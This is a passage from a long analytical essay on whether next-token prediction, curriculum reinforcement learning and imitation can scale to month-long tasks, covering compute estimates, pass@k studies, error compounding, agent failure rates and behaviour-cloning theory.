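Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in its model. Liu estimated it from an online game called *Human or Not?*, in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person. They were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which gives a slowdown factor between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game used several chatbots and Liu could find training compute only for GPT-4. The players were also members of the public, and trained experts with plenty of time might need less text to tell.

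The month-long project is the most relevant case for long tasks. Taken at face value, the direct approach implies that it requires far more computation than Cotra estimated, and her median for training on the longest tasks was 10^38 operations. So the compression argument may be right that lower loss eventually makes longer tasks possible, yet give no reason to expect this at any scale developers can afford.

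### Whether passing for human means doing the job

Barnett and Besiroglu intended these figures as upper bounds. They assume that a model must be at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. But a model can be that competent without working like a person, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style that no person would use. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of a git repository, which contains a program's code and the history of changes to it. If experts couldn't tell whether a programmer or an AI had produced it, that would be sufficient but not necessary evidence that the AI could program.

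The 10^35 operations that the Skeptic says "we'll need" are an upper bound, because a model that has to fool a good judge must also reproduce people's spelling mistakes, favourite phrases and other habits that don't affect the quality of the work. Epoch AI allows for methods that need less compute by moving its estimates towards 10^25, the scale of the largest training runs at the time. It keeps five-sevenths of the distance from 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32.

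The upper bound is only valid if the test is as long as the task. A model that passes for human over 5,600 tokens with the slower judge can still have a reducible loss of 0.0041 nats per token. Failing to connect March with November in the engineer's diary adds only 0.0006 to the loss, so the model could pass the test without having learned to make such connections. To pass for human over the diary's full 200,000 tokens, it would have to reduce its loss to about 0.0001, which is less than that failure alone adds. But the formula then gives a compute requirement of about 2 × 10^45 operations.

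A judge who misses many mistakes also lowers the compute needed to pass the test. If experts fail to notice a subtle mistake in a proof, the model needs less training to fool them, but the proof is still wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu partly avoid this problem by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time. That makes passing the test better evidence of competence, but it probably also lowers the slowdown factor and raises the compute required.

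Another assumption is that a large enough model can match human text arbitrarily closely. The formula uses the scaling law's floor, 1.69 nats per token, as the entropy of human text. That floor is a fitted estimate of the loss this kind of network approaches as size and data grow without limit, and a perfect predictor might do slightly better. For example, the network may not be able to perform enough steps to work out the last line of a calculation before it has to predict the next token.

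Suppose the true entropy were 1.68. The model's loss would always be at least 0.01 nats per token above it, and a judge ten times slower than ideal would detect the difference after about 2,300 tokens, however much compute went into training. The loss would follow the published curve exactly, but the length of convincing text the model could produce would stop growing. Nobody knows the entropy accurately enough to rule this out. Liu notes that Hoffmann and colleagues gave no margin of error for the floor, which converts to 0.54 bits per character, whereas most other estimates for English are around 0.8.

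Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that nobody had yet tested their method empirically, and they recommended studying how loss relates to benchmark scores. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), clear scaling laws exist only for how loss depends on model size and the amount of data from a fixed source, when the loss is measured on that same kind of data. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that, for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law can predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget. This counts against the Skeptic's suspicion that smooth loss curves are a poor guide to useful abilities. But these benchmarks consist mostly of short questions and exercises, so we can only guess whether a similar law holds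 for month-long projects.

### What a text predictor does not get to do

Suppose a model writes a chemistry paper that no reader can distinguish from a real one. It describes a sensible experiment and reports that the reaction yielded 73% of the possible product. If the model never ran the experiment, it made that number up. Uncertainty about the yield that the rest of the paper can't resolve is part of the irreducible loss, so training only rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over plausible yields. The paper could therefore convince every reader and still contribute nothing to chemistry. A judge who repeated the experiment would notice, but to pass that check the model would need to run experiments in a laboratory, which a low loss doesn't provide.

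Tools can also make a task much easier than the direct approach implies. A researcher can measure the yield instead of having to know it in advance, and she can use a computer for a calculation she couldn't do in her head. A model that can do the same may manage a project long before it could write a convincing record of one from memory. It would also have to react to what it found, for example by abandoning a method that kept failing. Whether learning from finished text teaches a model to do that is a separate question from how well the model predicts text.

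Published papers rarely include failed attempts, so a model that imitated the papers perfectly would go straight from the question to the method that worked. Supporters of the compression argument can answer that a model might have to reconstruct the missing work to predict the result. But the model would have to do so within the computation it performs before each token, whereas the researchers had months and could see the outcome of each attempt before choosing the next. The compression argument is more convincing for software, where more of the work is recorded.

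## The view that reinforcement learning supplies what text lacks

People who expect reinforcement learning to supply what text lacks think pretraining on text only has to make a model good enough to complete a long task occasionally. A trainer can then reward even rare successes, which makes later ones more likely.

The Believer in Patel's debate on Dwarkesh Podcast describes how reinforcement learning could teach a model longer tasks. A model manages a 500-line change to a program in 1 attempt out of 100. Training rewards that attempt, and the model comes to succeed 10 times in 100, then 90. The developers move on to changes of 1,000 lines, which the improved model sometimes gets right, and by then it can also criticise its own failures. If this works, the shortage of project records in text would matter much less, because every successful attempt produces a complete record of a job, including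 the dead ends that people leave out when they publish.

### Why practice has to start short

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 70% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. An attempt has a 0.7^20 chance of success, or about 1 in 1,250. If the model attempts each task 16 times, all the attempts fail on nearly 99 tasks in 100. Those tasks provide no training signal because no reward is above average.

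A five-step task of the same kind succeeds 1 time in 6, so about 95% of such tasks produce at least one success in 16 attempts. Once practice on short tasks has raised each step to 95%, the 20-step task succeeds about 1 time in 3, and the model can learn from it directly. Longer tasks require further improvement. A task of 167 steps, one for each hour of a working month, would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts at 95% per step, but about 1 time in 5 at 99%. Researchers use the term "curriculum" for a training order that moves from short or easy tasks to long or hard ones.

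### Chains of school maths problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a curriculum on tasks whose length they could control. They chained together grade-school maths problems from GSM8K so that each answer supplies a number in the next problem. In one example, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns, and a wallet in the second problem costs ten times that. The second answer is the $5 a girl still needs to buy the wallet, and the third problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter a man writes to two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. It sees all three problems together but gets a reward only if its final answer is 1,040. A program can build chains of any length this way, and nobody has to grade the intermediate steps.

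The main experiment used a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. It practised single problems for 200 training steps, then chains of two for another 200, and so on up to five. Other copies used the same amount of compute on single problems only, on chains of five only, or on a random mixture of lengths. The table gives the percentage of chains each copy solved:

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | Mixed lengths | Curriculum |
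|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 12.7 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 2.0 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The curriculum helped even on chains of six to eight problems, which the model had never practised, although the model still failed more than 96% of them. The intermediate results resemble the Believer's sequence. After practising chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four instead of 6.7%, so it had more successes to learn from when it began practising that length.

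Accuracy on single problems is a poor guide to accuracy on chains, in which each problem uses the answer to the previous one. One model solved 83% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it should have solved 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't train, such as keeping track of earlier results. Part of the gap may arise because inserting one answer into the next problem can produce awkward numbers.

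Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of less than two problems out of thirty. Ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 23% to 47%, but accuracy on geometry fell slightly.

Another of their experiments concerns the shortage of long examples. They halved the number of chains of four, the longest in that experiment, and added more single problems. The model reached almost the same accuracy on chains of four (16.1% instead of 16.6%) but needed 24% more training tokens. Extra compute could therefore replace some of the long examples.

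All of these tasks are tiny compared with a month's work. The model could write at most 1,536 tokens for a chain of five, and every step was the same sort of sum. The experiment supports the mechanism that the Believer described but gives little evidence about whether it extends to much longer or more varied tasks.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Motwani and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, a curriculum needs far fewer attempts than practising the full task from the start. Let q_j be the probability that the model gets step j right if all earlier steps were right. The probability of completing h steps is then

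s_h = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_h

Reinforcement learning uses N attempts to estimate how to change the model. For long tasks with one reward at the end, the estimate's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N × s_h, where s_h is the probability of completing all h steps, because an attempt is informative mainly when it succeeds. As h grows, s_h shrinks exponentially, so N has to grow exponentially. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 1,250.

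With a curriculum, the trainer adds step k only when the model has nearly mastered all the earlier ones. To complete H steps with an overall probability of c, the model must get each step right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where

(1 − ε)^H = c, which gives ε ≈ −ln(c) / H

For a 50% chance of completing 20 steps, each step needs a success rate of about 96.6%. Most attempts now reach the new step, so the model receives plenty of feedback about it. Progress is slowest just before the model masters the step, when failures are rare and the attempts needed per update are proportional to 1/ε, and therefore to H. Doubling the length of the task doubles both the attempts per update and the number of stages. The total number of attempts therefore grows polynomially with H, no longer exponentially. Grading every step separately would give the same rate of growth.

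The theorem assumes that pretraining has already produced a model that gets every step right some of the time, including the last step of the longest task. If a project depends on an idea the model never generates, the theorem gives no reason to think reinforcement learning will produce it. The theorem also requires a grader for every intermediate task length. Chains of sums are easy to grade at any length, but a half-finished drug trial may have no result that anyone can check.

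To keep the mathematics tractable, the proof also assumes that mistakes are final, so the model can't notice one and go back. It assumes that each depth has its own skill, which practice at shorter lengths neither improves nor damages, and that the model doesn't forget what it has mastered. Learning must also not slow down too sharply as a step approaches its target. The proof counts attempts without adjusting for the extra compute that longer ones take.

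The rarity of rewards also can't explain all of the experiment's results. In the simplified model, training on a random mixture of lengths works, though it takes about H times as long as a curriculum. In the experiment, the mixture left the model worse at chains of two than it had been before training. Training only on chains of five also failed, although the model solved 3.6% of them at the start. At that rate, if all the chains had been equally hard, 44% of them would have produced at least one success in 16 attempts.

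*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on outcomes, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded attempts to improve much on the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). The curriculum theorem in *h1* avoids that worst case by assuming occasional success at every step and a grader at every length.

### Whether practice adds ability

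In 2023, Patel's Skeptic replied to the Believer that reinforcement learning is good at bringing out abilities a model already has, but that nobody had shown it could add new ones. If so, reinforcement learning stops helping once the model reliably does what it could already do occasionally.

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average, compared with 2% for the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem,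 while the trained model never solves more than one of the two.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve, which suggests that new ability has to come from outside the model.

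Later results support the same conclusion. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model solved only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Much longer training did seem to add reasoning ability in that study, but only a modest amount.

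Critics of this evidence object that a model with enough attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that training then helps at every number of attempts (k). Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand, and found that the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved, but this is a small sample of easy mathematics.

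The narrowing may also depend on the training method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the quantity that training maximises, and in most settings the trained models beat the base model even at large k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards, as expected from the bootstrapping argument.

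Yue and colleagues suggested that their results might change if models could interact with an environment over many turns. This matters most for long tasks, because an agent that searches for something and reads the result can do things that no number of separate guesses would achieve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a base model and its trained version on 100 questions that required one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. Five questions became solvable after training and one stopped being solvable, a gain that could easily be chance. On maths problems that played no part in the training, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

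Other studies of agents found effects in the same direction. In *KARL* (2026), training improved the best result out of k attempts at every k, and the model solved tasks it had never solved before. Motwani and colleagues found that their curriculum-trained model still outperformed the original model on chains of six to eight problems even at 128 attempts, while ordinary training on single problems gave no such advantage.

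In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the next actions of a base model and a trained model in identical situations partway through a task. The trained model chose better in only 47% of the programming situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose better in 67% and went on to complete 38.5% of those tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. With only a few turns allowed, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared. Training had apparently taught it to recover from mistakes, which matters much more in a long task than in a short one.

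These results make the two sides seem to disagree less. Suppose training only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do, raising its success rate on each from 70% to 95%. On a single step, the base model can match the trained model if it gets two or three attempts. On a task of 100 steps, the base model succeeds about once in 3 quadrillion attempts, while the trained model succeeds about once in 170. Nobody could run enough attempts to find the base model's success, so for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability. Bringing out existing abilities may therefore be enough for long tasks, provided the model can already do all the steps.

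### Whether separate skills combine

A model that can do each step of a task may still fail if it has never combined them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at individual maths skills, but they usually failed at problems that needed two of those skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had the individual skills.

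Results are much better when training includes combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on linked triples. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the triples, compared with 40% after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model solved 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of steps, but some arrangements stayed difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, and recommended training on whole sequences of steps that a grader can check.

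A developer who wants a model to do month-long projects probably can't train it only on thousands of separate one-hour exercises. The curriculum also has to include tasks that combine these exercises, and the first examples of such tasks may have to come from text or human demonstrations.

### Patel's objection about learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) raises a different doubt. He points out that AI companies pay for an industry of training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

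Patel gives the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be taught to do this, since it is ordinary image classification. Patel thinks the researcher missed why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody wants to build a separate training program for every small judgement in every laboratory. A worker makes perhaps a hundred such judgements a day, and they change from day to day.

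Even if reinforcement learning added new abilities and a curriculum worked perfectly, a model could still do badly on a month-long project if it couldn't learn as it worked. A project that long involves many facts specific to it, such as why a colleague rejected the obvious design, and practice on thousands of other projects wouldn't teach the model those facts.

Patel considers the reply that companies need the training only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to make models learn as people do. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. An automated researcher also wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so he takes the companies' spending on teaching models such skills as a sign that they expect models to keep learning poorly from experience. But the companies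 may just want to sell a product that makes good slides now, whatever they expect later.

Another reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is more efficient than having each copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks that most jobs depend much more on knowledge of a particular company. In *h1*, training on school maths improved performance on logic puzzles. This suggests that trained skills can transfer to tasks the model hasn't practised, but it is not evidence that a model can learn how a particular laboratory works.

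In a June 2025 essay, Patel had already called the lack of continual learning, or learning after training, a huge bottleneck. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by thezvi, collects replies to that essay, several of which also apply to the later one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but he thinks these differences are of degree and already shrinking. He also thinks most useful tasks expose other weaknesses first. At the time, models couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, and he blamed confusion and poor agent skills more than a failure to learn on the job.

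Patel also worried that a model must work for hours before a trainer can tell whether it did a task correctly. thezvi answers that a job like preparing a tax return consists of small parts that a trainer can check one at a time. Checking the parts separately makes grading easier, but the experiments on combined skills suggest that the model would still need practice at complete returns.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the June essay but expected continual learning sooner. He expected AI programmers to speed up the research, so he gave it a 50% chance by the end of 2028, whereas Patel gave the same chance for 2032. Patel's December essay rejects that kind of shortcut, but it doesn't forecast a stall. He expects a company to release a first version of continual learning in 2026, thinks reaching human level may take another five to ten years, and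 expects AGI within a decade or two.

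## Whether a text imitator's errors build up over long tasks

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, but during a task it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that these mistakes must eventually ruin any long task. He put the argument on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University in 2023. "Autoregressive" means that the model takes each token it produces as input for the next. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the argument at the university in September 2025.

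Suppose that at each step a model has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and that it can never return. The probability that it is still correct after n steps is

P = (1 − e)^n

and the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.693 / e

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
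| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If every token counts as a step and any error is fatal, a model with 99.9% accuracy per token has about a 1 in 10^87 chance of finishing a 200,000-token task. Even a 50% chance of finishing would require an average of no more than one error per 290,000 tokens.

The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that once accuracy is high, small gains in it greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer. A model that completes 32 steps half the time has an accuracy of 97.9% per step. To do the same for 64 steps it needs 98.9%, for 128 steps 99.5%, and for 256 steps 99.7%. A single-step benchmark would therefore show smaller and smaller gains while the length of feasible tasks kept doubling.

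The formula doesn't show how much compute those gains require, though. If the rate of fatal errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in Liu's formula, ten times the compute would make the feasible task just 1.4 times longer.

### Errors a model can take back

LeCun's argument requires errors to be independent and impossible to repair. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people run, which often include a program that checks the output. If a model with recoverable errors fits these systems' results better, LeCun's formula describes them incorrectly.

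Models can complete much longer tasks if they can repair their mistakes. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them has a fatal error rate of 0.1%, which gives it an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that models which reason in writing sometimes write a wrong answer, then reconsider and correct it. The probability of being wrong then rises and falls again, which can't happen in LeCun's formula.

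The formula's prediction also depends on what counts as a step. Most tokens have several acceptable alternatives, and a misspelt comment in a program doesn't affect how the program runs. A 200,000-token job might contain only a few hundred decisions that could make it fail. But errors may not be independent, and if one mistake makes the next more likely, a model will do worse than the formula predicts.

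### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors build up even when a model is given the plan and all the facts it needs. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "apple", which stands for 12, and the second is "chair", which stands for −30, the correct totals are 12 and then −18. The words tell the model what to look up and the dictionary stays in its context, so any errors come from execution rather than from planning or remembering facts.

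The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns in both families, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

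If accuracy had been constant, a 50% success rate at 15 turns would imply about 95.5% accuracy per turn. The model's accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so it must have fallen as the task went on. Two obvious explanations are that the context had grown longer or that it had filled up with the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of a long context from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at that turn, so size had largely solved the problem of long context. But these models all did worse as the history contained more mistakes, and greater size didn't prevent it. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

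We would expect a good predictor of text to self-condition, making more errors when there are already errors in its context. A page of sums with ten errors probably comes from somebody careless, so the most likely continuation contains another error. A model that keeps making mistakes may therefore be predicting the page well while failing at the task. Lowering the loss on such pages wouldn't remove this effect, which is a problem for the view that better prediction is enough.

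Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to think in writing before they answer, didn't show the effect. Qwen3 models in their thinking mode kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models favor the right answer over the likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the models worked through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but removing old turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason, while asking those models to check their work didn't fully remove the effect.

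In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return only the final sum. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. The next table shows the most additions that each of several 2025 reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy per addition that this implies under LeCun's formula.

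| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by less than 0.2 percentage points per addition, but GPT-5 can do 18 times as many.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a project, because every step is the same, the model never has to choose between plans, and it can group the numbers within a single turn in any way. Sinha and colleagues regard success at their task as necessary for long work but not sufficient. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website. The result also fits the experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly improved what agents did after a mistake.

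### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

LeCun's formula counts steps, but nobody knows how many steps a real project has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with the time the task takes a person. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. METR's 50% time horizon h is then the agent's half-life, and the probability of completing a task of length t is

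P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's probability of completing it. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has a one-half chance of getting through each day. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from errors. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put models' 80% horizons at between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, while Ord's formula predicts about a third.

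People's results didn't fit a constant failure rate either. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so at that rate they should have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data mixed stronger and weaker workers.

In February 2026 he changed his mind about AI agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis with a more flexible curve:

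P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is his original formula. When k is below 1, failures become rarer as the task goes on. Every model's k came out below 1, typically around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much longer horizons but about the same k, so they failed less overall, but the way their success declined with task length was no closer to the pattern for people.

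For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the choice of k makes an enormous difference to a task that takes a working month of 167 hours:

| Failure rate during the task | k | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Falling, as in the fits to AI agents | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Falling, as in the fits to people | 0.37 | 12% |

We can't tell from METR's curves which row is right, because they combine different tasks. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of twenty-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy. The twenty-hour figure is twice what a constant failure rate would predict from the ten-hour figure. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task.

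Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity is general. When a horizon curve gives a k below 1, the failure rate within tasks may be falling, constant or rising, however precisely METR measures the curve.

Running the same task more than once helps show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. In the example, an agent that attempts each ten-hour task twice succeeds both times on 12.5% of them, the same as its success rate on single attempts at twenty-hour tasks. Zhao shows that this match indicates a constant failure rate within tasks. The chance of two successes is lower than the single-attempt success rate at twice the length if the failure rate falls during a task, and higher if it rises.

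In an older release of METR's data, repeated runs pointed to a rising failure rate for all five of the strongest models. In a newer release, they did so for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The calculation also assumes that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even if k is above 1, the reason may be that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, and treats the results as conditional on assumptions that the data can't verify. Still, the results remove the main support for the claim that agents fail less often as they get further into a task.

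### What the theory of imitation proves

Robotics researchers encountered the same problem long before language models. A car trained to steer from recordings of a good driver has examples only from the middle of the lane. Once it drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of how to recover, so it steers worse and drifts further.

The classical analysis, by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, puts a limit on the damage. Let ε be the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the expert encountered, and let H be the number of steps. The learner has about H chances to make its first mistake, and in the worst case each mistake costs it everything it could have earned in the remaining steps. If each step is worth one point, the expected loss is at most about

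H × ε × H = ε × H²

If the learner disagrees with the expert on one step in 10,000, it may lose one point out of 100 on a task of 100 steps, but 100 points out of 1,000 on a task of 1,000 steps. Making a task ten times longer can therefore multiply the loss by up to a hundred. If an expert corrects the learner's own attempts, the loss can be reduced so that it grows only in proportion to the task's length, as long as the learner can recover from a single bad action. Ordinary text contains no such corrections of a model's own work.

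Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the squared growth isn't inevitable for a learner trained with the same logarithmic loss as a language model. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the expected shortfall is at most about

R × ln|Π| / N

N is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of models training could choose between, and R is the maximum total reward for a task. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, R is 1 and the length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

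An elimination argument explains how this is possible. Suppose a candidate model would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of complete demonstrations. Its chance of agreeing with all of 100 demonstrations is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so training almost certainly rules it out. This is true whether a demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. Longer demonstrations give a model more chances to err, but they also give training more steps at which to detect a bad candidate. A model that remains rarely departs from the expert at any step, and until it does, it encounters only situations that the expert also encountered.

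The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the candidate models must reproduce the expert exactly.
- The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, the length would come back into the formula.
- The reward for the whole task must not grow with its length. If every step earns a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to H.
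- For experts who act partly at random, as people do when they write, the need for demonstrations can again grow with the square of the length when every step earns points. With a single grade at the end it does not, but cutting the possible shortfall to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by training imitators on recordings of a simulated walking robot and of the Atari game BeamRider, varying the number of steps. After the researchers adjusted for the larger total rewards of longer tasks, the imitators did no worse as the tasks got longer, and did slightly better in BeamRider. Small language models gave a similar but less clear result.

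This answers the claim that imitation must fail at long tasks for mathematical reasons. It is a much weaker answer to the scarcity argument, because N counts complete demonstrations of the long task. The hypothetical training set with one token in a thousand from project records held 15,000 records of a million tokens each. For a model with a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, ln|Π|, the log of the number of possible parameter settings, is about 11 billion. Dividing that by 15,000 gives a limit far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Training on other text rules out most of those settings before the model learns from any project record, but the theorem doesn't measure how many remain.

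The first condition, that some candidate model exactly matches the source, is also the least realistic. A language model with room for 100,000 tokens of context can't exactly reproduce an engineer whose November diary entry depends on something she wrote 150,000 tokens earlier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no candidate matches the source. It measures how far a model's complete texts differ from real ones on a scale where zero is a perfect match. In the worst case, next-token training can produce a model whose error is about H times that of the best candidate, where H is the length of the text in tokens. If the best candidate has an error of 0.0001, training may produce a model with an error of 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens, and a useless one for texts of 10,000.

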